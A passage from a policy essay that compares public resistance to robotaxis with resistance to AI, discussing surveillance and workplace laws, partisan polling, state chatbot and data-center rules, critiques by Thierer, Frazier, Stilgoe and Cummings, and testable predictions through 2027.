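People who object to being filmed by robotaxis have won almost nothing, because they rarely organize and no agency has to consult them. The same kind of complaint has done better at work, where employees share an employer and often a union. One of the four California workplace laws restricts AI that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, and another generally prohibits surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. Both laws are narrow, and the bathroom ban would probably have passed without any worry about AI.

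Cities can also refuse surveillance when they are the buyers. San Francisco's supervisors, who could do little about Waymo, barred the city's own police from using facial recognition in 2019. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator got OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks, which shows that a privacy objection can keep out a popular product where an agency has the power and the duty to act on it. The United States has no such national agency.

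In 2026, the refusal to assist surveillance that caused the most trouble came from a supplier. Axios reports that Anthropic infuriated the Trump administration by keeping safeguards that prevent its models from being used for mass domestic surveillance. Public opinion may have made it easier for Anthropic to refuse, but no vote or agency required it to, and the government could look for another supplier.

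### Party

Public trust in AI companies is splitting along party lines. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024, and the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026. Anthropic's gap was only one point. In the past year, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI, while 32% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats expected it to hurt their careers and pay. Age divides people about as much, with Generation Z nine points more worried about work than millennials.

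So far the rules haven't followed this split. Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed companion-chatbot laws, as did New York and Hawaii. The House passed a children's online safety package in June with large majorities from both parties (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026)). Ohio, which voted for Trump three times, held more votes against data centers than any other state, even though Trump has embraced the industry and warned states not to regulate it.

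Party affiliation could matter more in Congress, where campaigns have begun to use AI as an issue against their opponents. In late October, Democrats bought $4 million of advertising to test whether anxiety about AI could be used against Republican incumbents in four House districts (Curi 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). In state legislatures, bills about a child's death or higher electricity costs can still get votes from both parties.

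### Other lessons from driverless cars

In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier blame the failure of the 2017 federal bills on bad-faith arguments. They note that more than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024, and believe earlier deployment would have prevented many of these deaths, though not all. They expect the same mistake with AI, on which more than 1,500 proposals are pending across the country, and want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

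The history is the weakest part of their argument. In 2017 nobody had crash data that could show driverless cars were safer. Fleets also stayed small for years in Texas and Arizona, which had opened their roads early, so the law wasn't what kept them small. New York's ban rests on a traffic law, and the federal bills would have left traffic law to the states.

They are right more generally that people who would benefit from a technology often can't organize because they don't know who they are. Nobody can name the pedestrian whom a Waymo in Boston would have spared. If AI speeds up the discovery of a drug, the patients who would have died without it won't be at the hearing either. The three conditions therefore favor objections over benefits, whatever the merits. But the conditions are just as unfair to people whom an AI disaster might kill, who don't know who they are either. Thierer and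 Frazier's national rule would remove state limits on the development of leading models, where public pressure is already weakest, but would not affect town votes on data centers, because those are about land.

In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist at University College London, draws lessons from the 2016 death of a Tesla driver who had Autopilot engaged. He argues that discussions of risk tend to become discussions of purpose, because what counts as "safe enough" depends on what the technology is for. He thinks the public should help decide a technology's aims while they can still change. He also criticizes companies for keeping what they learn from accidents to themselves, and wants them to share their data. Tesla responded to the crash with more automation and better software, and outsiders learned little.

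The gaps in other robotaxi companies' crash data and Cruise's silence about the dragging make a strong case for sharing data. AI companies hold nearly all the evidence about how their chatbots behave, so more places should adopt outside audits like California's.

His proposal about aims is appealing but harder to test. Voters in Ohio could only approve or reject a building, usually after a developer had become interested in the area. They couldn't ask for a smaller one or one that served local needs. Mahoney writes that Black environmental activists have long demanded a real say in whether polluting facilities get built near them. An earlier say might produce better terms and fewer flat refusals, but it might also give organized groups another chance to refuse. And a meeting about purposes wouldn't do much for a driver who expects to lose her living. Comparing towns where developers negotiated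 first with towns where they didn't could be very informative.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA on safety, thinks that the failures themselves carry over. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* sets out five lessons that Cummings drew:

1. Automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer.
2. AI fails in ways that are hard to predict.
3. It copes badly with uncertainty.
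4. It needs constant maintenance, because the world changes.
5. Its failures affect whole systems, as when about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and jammed a street.

Cummings wants permits, limits on where AI may operate, and more technical staff in government, but considers calls for a ban or even a pause irresponsible.

Later events have supported much of this. The software release that sent Waymos past stopped school buses was a programmer's error spread across a fleet, and Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan was a failure of a whole system. Other parts are less convincing now. Cummings wrote that a language model may give you nonsense while a self-driving car can kill you, but the Raine case has made that distinction less clear. The claim that AI cannot handle unfamiliar situations was also made about much weaker systems. The larger difficulty is that California could suspend Cruise in 2023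 and bar Waymo from freeways in 2026 only because both companies needed permits from its DMV. A chatbot's failure can be just as revealing, but there may be no official responsible for noticing it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Waymo needed permission before it could carry paying passengers, but OpenAI released ChatGPT without asking anyone, and it reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Blocking chatbots would therefore mean taking away something people use every week, while opponents of robotaxis in New York and Washington only had to keep a service out. Opponents of chatbots can still win conditions, as parents have done, but they probably can no longer block ordinary products outright.

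Geography also matters less for AI, because local bodies have real power over data centers but almost no power over what could be AI's worst consequences. A city that bars robotaxis avoids their harms and gives up their benefits. But a town that bars a data center can still suffer a cyberattack that someone plans with a model running a thousand miles away, and its residents can still lose their jobs to that model.

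Better performance answers the safety objection to driverless cars, but it can create one for the most capable AI, since a model that is better at finding flaws in software is also more useful to a criminal. Anthropic's new Mythos Preview model was so good at hacking that in April 2026 the company gave it only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their systems.

Crash statistics are little help with this kind of danger. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster. By the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, it would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher than that. A good record over a year or two would be reassuring about small, frequent harms, but it would be almost no evidence that the risk of disaster was low.

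The hypothesis doesn't explain fear of such capabilities well. There is no building to point to and, so far, no famous victim, yet the fear has changed what companies do. In Anthropic's case, the developer itself had the power to refuse to release the system. Security agencies can also press a company or warn its customers, mostly out of public view. A developer can refuse long before any public campaign, but the refusal lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and a competitor may release something similar.

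Legislators have also acted on the fear. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and ABC News describes other states that want developers to prevent a catastrophe. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill the year before. Warnings from the developers themselves probably had much of the effect that a visible accident has elsewhere. This is evidence that expert warnings can lead to regulation before anyone is visibly harmed, at least when the rule the experts want is modest.

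### Predictions that could fail

The following predictions cover events through the end of 2027, unless another date appears.

Opponents of data centers will keep winning most local votes. If developers win more than a quarter of at least 20 local measures, voters are less opposed than the November results suggest, or companies have found terms that satisfy them. New York offers an earlier test, because a bill with stricter rules than Governor Hochul's pause is on its way to her desk (Dalban (2026), *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). She will probably sign some version of it. A veto would count only mildly against the prediction, because one official can block a bill for many reasons, as Mills did in Maine.

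At least five more states will pass laws on chatbots and minors, and no state will stop adults from using general-purpose chatbots. Congress will be slower than the states. A Senate committee has advanced four proposals of its own, some about chatbots, and several senators have called the House's package on children's online safety "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). A federal law on chatbots and children before this Congress ends in early January would show that concern about children can get a bill through two chambers that disagree much faster than the robotaxi bills got through.

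**Jobs.** More states will require employers to disclose layoffs caused by AI, but no state will let a public body block such layoffs in ordinary office work. If one did, that would refute the claim that fears about job losses lead only to notice and compensation. New rules that reserve tasks for people will mostly protect licensed occupations. If they protect unlicensed office workers at least as often, licensing matters less than the California case suggests.

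States will pass more new laws on AI monitoring of employees than on how long private companies may keep video of people in the street. If the opposite happened, it would mean that unorganized bystanders have more influence than the robotaxi cases suggest.

At least a quarter of new local limits on data centers will come from counties that Trump carried in 2024. A smaller share would suggest that the growing partisan gap in trust has started to affect local rules as well as poll responses.

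**Dangerous capabilities.** The next time a leading American model is kept from general release because it is too dangerous, the developer or the national government will make that decision. If a state agency, a court or a popular vote blocks such a release first, before any AI disaster, then the public can govern a danger it cannot see, and the hypothesis is wrong about the most important objection.
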